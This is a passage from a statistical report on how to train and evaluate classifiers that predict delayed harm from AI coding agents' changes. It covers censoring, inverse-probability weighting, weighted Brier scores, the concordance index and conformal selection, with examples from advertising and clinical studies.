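| Devin | 2,595 | 410 (15.8%) | 14.5% | 12.2% to 28.0% |
| Humans | 3,076 | 41 (1.3%) | 11.5% | 11.3% to 12.7% |

About 3% of changes were missing overall, but half of those were Devin's. Codex's revert rate stays lower even in the worst case for the missing changes. Devin's rate might not stay higher than the human rate, because their ranges overlap slightly. But it would fall below the human rate only if almost none of Devin's missing changes had been reverted and at least about two thirds of the missing human ones had.

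Kraishan labeled changes as reverted using the messages of later commits to each change's most heavily edited file. This method misses cases where developers rewrite bad code without calling it a revert, and it may count a commit that undid somebody else's change to the same file.

Rahman and colleagues' file classifier has no fixed horizon. They watched every change for at least five months, but labeled a file 1 if any later commit touched it before 31 December 2025, so older files had more time to get a 1. The median Devin change was merged on 9 April, which left 266 days for a later commit to touch its files. The median change by assistants such as Copilot and Codex was merged on 18 June, which left 196 days. Labeling a file 1 only if a commit touched it within 150 days of the merge would give every file the same horizon, and the existing records already cover that period.

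Censoring probably has little effect on the results, because the median time to modification was about ten days. The study's main comparison should also hold, because both models used the same labels. The model based on the words in the code had an AUROC of 0.70, and the one that used only the file's size and recent changes had an AUROC of 0.78.

A more serious obstacle to using this classifier in a guardrail is that modification doesn't reliably indicate harm. Later commits touched 79.7% of the agents' files. Judging by keywords, only 35.6% of the commits that modified agents' lines were bug fixes, and many others added features or tidied the code. Rahman and colleagues also point out that code may stay unmodified because nobody has found its defects yet.

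### What waiting costs

Training only on complete records means using old data. With a 90-day horizon and 30 days for reports to arrive, the newest training example is 120 days old on the day of training. If the operator retrains every three months, that example is about 210 days old when the next classifier replaces this one. An agent may have changed versions more than once by then.

The published studies have the same limitation. Kraishan's changes date from December 2024 to July 2025, but the paper appeared in September 2026. Kraishan warns that the conclusions may not apply to later versions of the agents. Even the 20-step experiment, which did not have to wait for labels, used models such as Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, both released in 2024.

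Whether old records are good enough depends on how quickly the risk changes. An analyst can estimate this by training on the older half of the complete records and testing on the newer half. If predicted and observed rates still agree, waiting for records to finish makes the predictions only slightly worse. If they don't, the classifier has to learn from recent actions with unfinished records.

### How advertisers learn from recent clicks

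Advertisers have faced this trade-off for longer, because they bid for each ad space based on the predicted chance of a purchase. Yasui and colleagues cite a finding that 11.3% of traffic came from new campaigns, which would be missing from the training data if the model waited for final labels. *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (2022), by Hui Gao and Yihan Yang, describes how waiting 30 days leaves a model badly out of date, while labeling clicks at once makes it badly biased.

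Olivier Chapelle's *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014) added a second model, which predicts how long a conversion takes. It assumes that delays follow an exponential distribution, with a rate λ that depends on the features. If p is the chance that a click ever leads to a conversion, the chance that it still will after e days without one is

p × exp(−λe) / (1 − p + p × exp(−λe))

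Suppose p is 20% and the average delay is 30 days. A click with no conversion after 30 days then has an 8.4% chance of converting later. The method can alternate between estimating these chances for all unfinished clicks and refitting both models as if each click were partly a conversion. This resembles splitting each undetermined case in two, but the split depends on the case's features. The analyst multiplies p by 1 − exp(−λτ) to get the risk within a fixed horizon.

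The weak point is the assumption that delays follow an exponential curve. Yasui and colleagues found a daily cycle in the delays, which such a curve cannot reproduce. Harm that comes at the end of each quarter would fit the curve even worse.

Yasui and colleagues weight the labels, which avoids assuming a shape for the delay distribution. They keep unfinished cases as 0 but reduce their weight by the chance that the 0 is wrong, and they increase the weight of observed conversions to account for those that haven't appeared yet. In the example of 1,000 changes, half of the harm has appeared by day 30, so the 50 harmful changes with 30-day records each get a weight of 2. Of the 450 clean changes with 30-day records, 50 will still cause harm, so each of the 450 gets a weight of 8/9. The changes with 90-day records keep a weight of 1. The weights then add up to 200 for harmful changes and 800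 for harmless ones, which gives a harm rate of 20%.

To estimate the weights, the method applies an earlier cutoff to the data, for example a week before the actual end. Some clicks with no conversion by the earlier cutoff converted before the actual end, so their labels would have been wrong. Two helper models learn from these cases how likely a label is to be wrong, given the click's features and age. The gap between the two dates has to be long enough to reveal most late conversions. A longer gap makes the labels more reliable, but the helper models then have to learn from older clicks.

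On the Criteo data, this method had a log loss of 0.393, compared with 0.399 for Chapelle's model and 0.408 for a logistic regression that ignored delays. It trained in about two hours, while Chapelle's model took 140. Yasui and colleagues ran a two-week live test on the seven-day campaign, randomly assigning each request to the old or the new model. The new model brought in 31% more conversions and spent 28% more, with no significant change in the cost per conversion. The old model had bid too little because its predictions were too low.

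Tejera Vicente and colleagues recently built on Gao and Yang's method with one that works like the discrete-time survival models described earlier. It divides the 12 days into four intervals, ending on days 1, 4, 8 and 12. One neural network predicts the chance of conversion in each interval for people who have not converted before it. The part for the first day can learn from yesterday's views, while the part for the last interval uses views that are 12 days old. The network also predicts clicks, which are more common than conversions and so give it more data to learn from. On the Criteo data, its average prediction was off by 0.26 percentage points, compared with 0.47 for the weighting method of Yasui and colleagues and 3.4 for the plain network.

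Its rule for choosing training data still contains a little of the old mistake. A person who converts counts toward an interval immediately, but a person who has not converted counts only once the interval is over. The training data for each unfinished interval therefore include too many conversions, which may explain why the predictions for most intervals were slightly too high. Selecting by date within each interval would fix this.

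An operator of a coding agent could do the same with two intervals. The model for the first 30 days would learn from every change at least 30 days old, including the early changes of a new version. The model for days 31 to 90 would use only changes at least 90 days old. The prediction for the first 30 days would then be fairly up to date, but the prediction for days 31 to 90 would still be based on older versions.

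## How can the classifier be tested when the test outcomes are unfinished too?

Analysts test a classifier on actions held back from training. Those actions come from the same logs, so many of their labels are unknown too, and the shortcuts that bias training also bias the test. Suppose a classifier trained without undetermined cases predicts a 27.3% risk of harm for each of the 1,000 changes in the example. If the analyst also drops the undetermined cases from the test data, the observed harm rate is 27.3%, and the classifier looks perfectly calibrated even though the true risk is 20%. The same problem explains the gap between training and test scores in Reps and colleagues' simulation.

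### The Brier score and its weighted version

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the labels, so lower is better. For actions with true risk F and predicted risk p, its expected value is

F(1 − p)² + (1 − F)p² = (p − F)² + F(1 − F)

The last term does not depend on the prediction, so the score is lowest at p = F. Statisticians call a score proper if the true probabilities give the best expected value.

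Erika Graf and colleagues introduced a version for censored data in 1999. It multiplies each squared error by the same IPCW weight as in training. Its expected value equals that of the ordinary score because the weights cancel the probabilities of observation:

Harmful actions: ∫₀^τ [G(u|x) / G(u|x)] dF(u|x) × (1 − p)² = F(τ|x) (1 − p)²

Harmless actions: [G(τ|x) / G(τ|x)] × (1 − F(τ|x)) p² = (1 − F(τ|x)) p²

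For the 1,000 changes, three constant predictions have these scores:

| Prediction for every change | Undetermined cases dropped | Undetermined cases counted as harmless | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.213 | **0.128** | 0.163 |
| 20% (true risk) | 0.204 | 0.130 | **0.160** |
| 27.3% | **0.198** | 0.143 | 0.165 |

On each test set, the prediction that scores best is the one that training would produce if it treated undetermined cases the same way. The true risk scores best only when the score is weighted. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) derives the weighted Brier score as a special case of a proper score, provided that G is correct for each x.

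Differences in the Brier score can look negligible when harm is rare. If every change has a 4% risk of harm, a classifier that correctly predicts 4% has an expected score of 0.0384, and one that predicts 8% has an expected score of 0.0400. Yet a guardrail that blocks changes with a predicted risk above 5% would allow every change with the first classifier and none with the second, so the analyst also needs to check calibration directly.

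### Calibration and AUROC with weights

To draw a calibration curve, the analyst groups the test actions by predicted risk and compares each group's average prediction with its weighted share of harm. *A Unified Survival Benchmark for Temporal Dropout Risk Prediction in Learning Analytics* (2026), which compares models that predict when students drop out, does this at weeks 10, 20 and 30, adjusting the observed dropout rates for censoring.

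The adjustment matters for kinds A and B:

| | Kind A | Kind B |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction after training without undetermined cases | 33.3% | 26.9% |
| Harm rate in test data without undetermined cases | 33.3% | 26.9% |
| Weighted harm rate in test data | 20% | 24% |

The weights also provide a check on G. If G is correct, the weights in any large group of actions should add up to roughly the number of actions in the group, including undetermined ones. In the example of the operator's and customers' repositories, the pooled G gave total weights of 1,600 and 400 for two groups of 1,000 changes, which reveals the error. (The check cannot detect customers who leave because harm is coming.)

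AUROC at the horizon compares actions that caused harm by τ with actions known to be harmless at τ. The weighted version weights each pair by the product of its two actions' weights, then computes the weighted share of pairs in which the harmful action has the higher predicted risk, counting ties as half. *Source projection for calibrated transfer learning in survival prediction* (2026) gives a formula for this version.

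Ranking kind B above kind A is correct and has a true AUROC of 0.529. The weighted estimate is also 0.529. Without weights, the correct order gets 0.462 and the reversed order gets 0.538, so an analyst would choose the wrong order.

The same weights can help estimate how a guardrail performs at its threshold. *Accounting for Censoring in Performance Metrics for Event Time Data*, a guide from the tidymodels collection of R packages, gives an example with 500 simulated test cases, 391 of which had known labels at one evaluation time. In the weighted estimates, the model flagged 66.8% of the cases with an event and passed 82.3% of those without one.

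### The KKBox study

The weighted Brier score can still favor the worse model. Kvamme and Borgan found this when predicting how long customers of the music service KKBox would keep their subscriptions. The records stopped on 29 January 2017, and all censoring was administrative.

Two neural networks of similar structure were trained on 100,000 customers. One was a discrete-time survival model. The other combined classifiers for 150 times, each trained without the customers whose outcome at that time was still unknown. Excluding them biases the classifiers toward predicting that customers will leave, and the bias grows at later times because more records are unfinished.

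Yet the classifiers had better Brier scores than the survival model at later times on another 100,000 customers, when Kvamme and Borgan estimated G from a single Kaplan–Meier curve. When they instead estimated G from the customers' features with another neural network, the survival model scored better at most times, but the classifiers still did better at the latest ones. The result also depended heavily on the maximum weight they allowed.

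They attribute the remaining problem to features that reveal when observation will end. For example, suppose the two agent versions from earlier, with 500 changes each and only 30-day records for the new one, both have a true risk of 20%. One classifier correctly predicts 20% for every change, and another predicts 20% for the old version and 100% for the new one. With the pooled G, the correct classifier scores 0.160 and the other scores 0.128. The wrong classifier gets the better score because the only known labels from the new version belong to the 50 changes that caused harm, and a prediction of 100% is right for those.

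A better estimate of G does not solve this. As in training, every known label then gets a weight close to 1, which amounts to dropping the undetermined cases. Kvamme and Borgan proved that the predictions that minimize the resulting score are those a classifier approaches when trained without the undetermined cases.

In a simulation where all cases had the same survival curve, a classifier with a feature that revealed the censoring time got a better weighted score than the true curve. Two more realistic simulations had 10,000 training cases each. When the censoring time depended on many features in a complicated way, the survival model scored better than the classifiers, as it should have, except when the weights used the exact censoring times. When the censoring time was a simple function of five features, the classifiers got better weighted scores than the survival model, although they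 did worse on complete outcomes.

Kvamme and Borgan's solution is the administrative Brier score, which uses only cases with complete potential follow-up:

Administrative Brier score = average of (label − p)² over all test actions with C ≥ τ

It needs neither weights nor an estimate of G. It ranked the better model first in all the simulations and ranked the survival model first on the KKBox data. In the example of 1,000 changes, it uses the 500 with 90-day records. It gives 0.160 for a prediction of 20% and 0.165 for a prediction of 27.3%, the same values as the weighted score.

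But it cannot test predictions for a group of actions if all of them are too recent. In the example of two agent versions, both classifiers score 0.160 because only the old version's changes count. The absurd prediction for the new version no longer improves the score, but does not worsen it either. The analyst has to wait until some of the new version's changes reach day 90.

The administrative score also requires C for every action, which the analyst does not have when logs disappear or customers leave. The analyst can instead select test actions by date, then weight them for the other losses using a G that describes only those losses.

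Kvamme and Borgan expect this problem mainly with flexible methods such as neural networks, which can learn the censoring times from the features. They suspect that other weighted measures, including the weighted concordance index, have the same flaw.

### Should G come from the training data or the test data?

Researchers disagree about which data to estimate G from. Graf and colleagues used the test data, but Kvamme and Borgan used the training data because a flexible censoring model can overfit the test data. Software often uses the training data too. tidymodels fits a Kaplan–Meier curve for censoring whenever it trains a survival model, and scikit-survival's Python function *sksurv.metrics.brier_score* takes the training records as an input.

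Prince, Bommert and colleagues (2025), in *On the estimation of inverse-probability-of-censoring weights*, tested the choice on simulated data. They generated 1,000 datasets for each setting, estimated G from the training data, the test data or both together, and compared the weighted Brier score with its expected value without censoring. They varied the size of each part from 25 to 500 cases and the share of censored cases from 20% to 80%. There were five scenarios:

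| What censoring depended on | Model for G | Which data gave the best estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the features | Kaplan–Meier | No systematic difference |
| Ten features | Cox | Test data, by a little |
| Ten features | Kaplan–Meier, which ignores them | Test data, by a little |
| Ten features | Cox, lasso, random forest or XGBoost | Test data for Cox and random forest |
| Ten features, with 50 irrelevant ones added | The same four | Test data for all except the lasso |

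The lasso here is a Cox model that shrinks unimportant effects to zero. Leaving out the features that affected censoring made the score less accurate, especially with 100 or more cases. There was no sign that estimating G from the test data made models look better than they were.

They also analyzed 121,798 American breast cancer records, of which about 93% were censored. With a Cox model for G, the choice of data hardly mattered. With random forests and XGBoost, it mattered under default settings, but much less after tuning.

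The choice between training and test data for estimating the weights matters most when observation ends differently in the two datasets, and Prince and colleagues recommend the test data in that case. This will be common with AI agents, because analysts often train on older actions and test on newer ones. Suppose every record covers either 30 or 90 days, and the 90-day records make up half of the training data but only a fifth of the test data. Among 1,000 test changes with a 20% risk of harm within 90 days, 100 cause harm by day 30. Of the other 900, 180 stay under observation, and 20 of these cause harm later. The correct weight for these 180 is 5. With a weight of 2 from the training data, the estimated risk is (100 + 40) / (140 + 320), or 30.4%, and a classifier that correctly predicts 20% appears to understate the risk.

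Small test sets are a bigger problem than the choice of data. Prince and colleagues report that the weighted score was often off by 0.2 to 0.3 when samples or event counts were small. A constant prediction of 50% always scores 0.25, so errors of that size make the score useless. They also capped every weight at 5, so their results provide little evidence about tests in which a few actions have very large weights.

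### The dispute over the concordance index

The concordance index, or C-index, is the share of comparable pairs in which the case with the higher predicted risk has its event first. *Position* argues that survival researchers rely on it far too much. Its survey of 92 papers from 2023 to 2025 found that about 72% used measures that did not match their stated goal, or did not justify or correct for their assumptions about censoring.

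The main objection to the C-index is that it ignores the size of the predicted risk. It is also not a proper score for the risk at a fixed horizon, because it depends on the order of events before the horizon. For example, kind B has a higher 90-day risk than kind A, but A's harm comes earlier. If early harms follow the same timing for both kinds, the change of kind A causes harm first in 19.6% of A-B pairs, and the change of kind B causes harm first in another 19.6%. The C-index is therefore 0.5 whichever kind the classifier ranks higher, even with complete outcomes. The AUROC at 90 days is 0.529 if the classifier correctly ranks B higher and 0.471 if it ranks A higher.

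Censoring adds another bias to the concordance index. Harrell's version, the most common, uses only pairs whose order is known, and these are not a representative sample. Uno's version corrects for this with IPCW. *Position* recommends that a measure should need no stronger assumptions about censoring than the model does. Kim and colleagues used Kaplan–Meier weights for all their measures and acknowledged that these weights require censoring to be independent of the features, a stronger assumption than their models need.

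*Position* tested the measures in a simulation with a Cox model and several kinds of censoring. Between random censoring and strong dependence between T and C, the model's true C-index fell from 0.634 to 0.609 and its true time-averaged Brier score rose from 0.090 to 0.245. The measures calculated from censored data became increasingly biased, and some could improve when the model had become worse.

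Defenders of the C-index say that it suits general comparisons of methods and often improves along with other measures. *Position* argues in reply that models trained only to rank have done poorly on calibration. In the KKBox study, the bias favored the classifiers over the survival model, which contradicts another defense, that censoring biases every model's score on a dataset equally and so keeps comparisons fair.

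The C-index is reasonable if an operator wants to know which changes will fail first. AUROC at the horizon is more relevant if the operator wants to send the riskiest tenth of changes to a reviewer. A guardrail with a fixed limit needs calibration at the horizon.

The weighted measures are all unreliable if observation tends to end when harm is near. Lillelund, Qi and Greiner (2026), in *Overcoming Dependent Censoring in the Evaluation of Survival Models*, propose a copula-based Brier score, but the analyst must still assume a form of dependence between T and C.

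### Guarantees for actions declared safe

An operator may want to limit how often the actions a guardrail allows cause harm. If the operator tries many thresholds on test data and keeps the most permissive one that looks safe, it may look safe only by luck. *Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon* studied this problem for cancer patients, with a limit of 10% on the event rate among those selected as low-risk. In one simulation, thresholds chosen this way exceeded the limit about 19% of the time, although each confidence bound was meant to fail at most 10% of the time.

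The analyst can test thresholds in a fixed order, from strict to permissive, using weighted outcomes to calculate an upper confidence bound on the event rate at each one. The analyst keeps the last threshold before the bound first exceeds the limit. With a 90% confidence level, the true event rate stays within the limit in about 90% of repetitions of this procedure.

The other solution is conformal selection. It compares each new patient's score with the scores of earlier patients who had the event, weighted by 1/G(T|x), and limits the expected share of events among the selected patients. This usually selects more patients, but the guarantee holds only on average. If a method selects nobody in 90 of 100 groups, and every patient it selects in the other ten has the event, the average share of events is still 10%. The paper therefore recommends selecting nobody if the estimated chance of selecting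 anyone is below 90%.

The researchers tried these methods on records of 7,000 lung cancer patients, using 1,000 at a time to set the threshold and another 1,000 to test it. The table gives the average number of patients selected, with their event rate in brackets. The rates are ranges because some outcomes were undetermined.

| Horizon | Survival model used as it is | Thresholds tested in order | Conformal selection |
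|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 833 (9–12%) | 740 (8–11%) | 874 (10–12%) |
| 6 months | 501 (17–24%) | 17 (9–17%) | 140 (10–18%) |
| 9 months | 392 (23–34%) | 0 | 17 (12–26%) |

At longer horizons, the uncorrected model selected hundreds of patients whose event rate was well above the limit. The other methods selected few or none, so a guardrail that used them would block nearly everything.

Both methods assume conditionally independent censoring and a G that stays above some positive value up to the horizon. Plain weighting also requires the estimated G to approach the true one as the data grow. The augmented version, which adds predicted outcomes, requires only that either the model of G or the outcome model be correct. When the researchers deliberately made the estimate of G worse, plain weighting let through more events than the limit allowed, while the augmented version stayed within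 the limit because its outcome model was correct.

*Conformal prediction for censored life history data* (Mao, 2026) extends conformal prediction to outcomes that build up over time, such as the number of days a patient spends out of hospital in a year. The aim is a range that contains the outcome for 90% of new patients. An unfinished record can sometimes be enough to tell whether the outcome will fall within the range. If the range is at most ten days in hospital and a patient has already spent eleven there, the outcome will be outside the range whatever happens next. Mao evaluates G at the moment when this becomes certain, which gives smaller weights and uses more of the data.

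In simulations with 40% of records censored and 400 patients for calibration, the average range for days alive was 95 days wide with ordinary weighting, 64 with the earlier weights, and 46 after adding predicted outcomes, compared with 45 with complete records. The ranges from all of these methods contained the outcome about 90% of the time.

The assumptions about G are the same as for selecting low-risk patients. Mao used another simulation to measure what happens when the model for G is wrong. One risk factor affected both illness and loss to follow-up. When the model for G left it out, coverage with weighting alone fell to 78.4%. Adding a correct outcome model raised coverage to 91.1%, but when both models left out the risk factor, it was 72.7%.

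These guarantees also assume that new cases come from the same population as the earlier ones. Mao notes that additional weights can correct for a different mix of patients if patients with the same features have the same prognosis. A new agent version can violate that condition because it may cause harm more or less often than the old version on changes that look identical.
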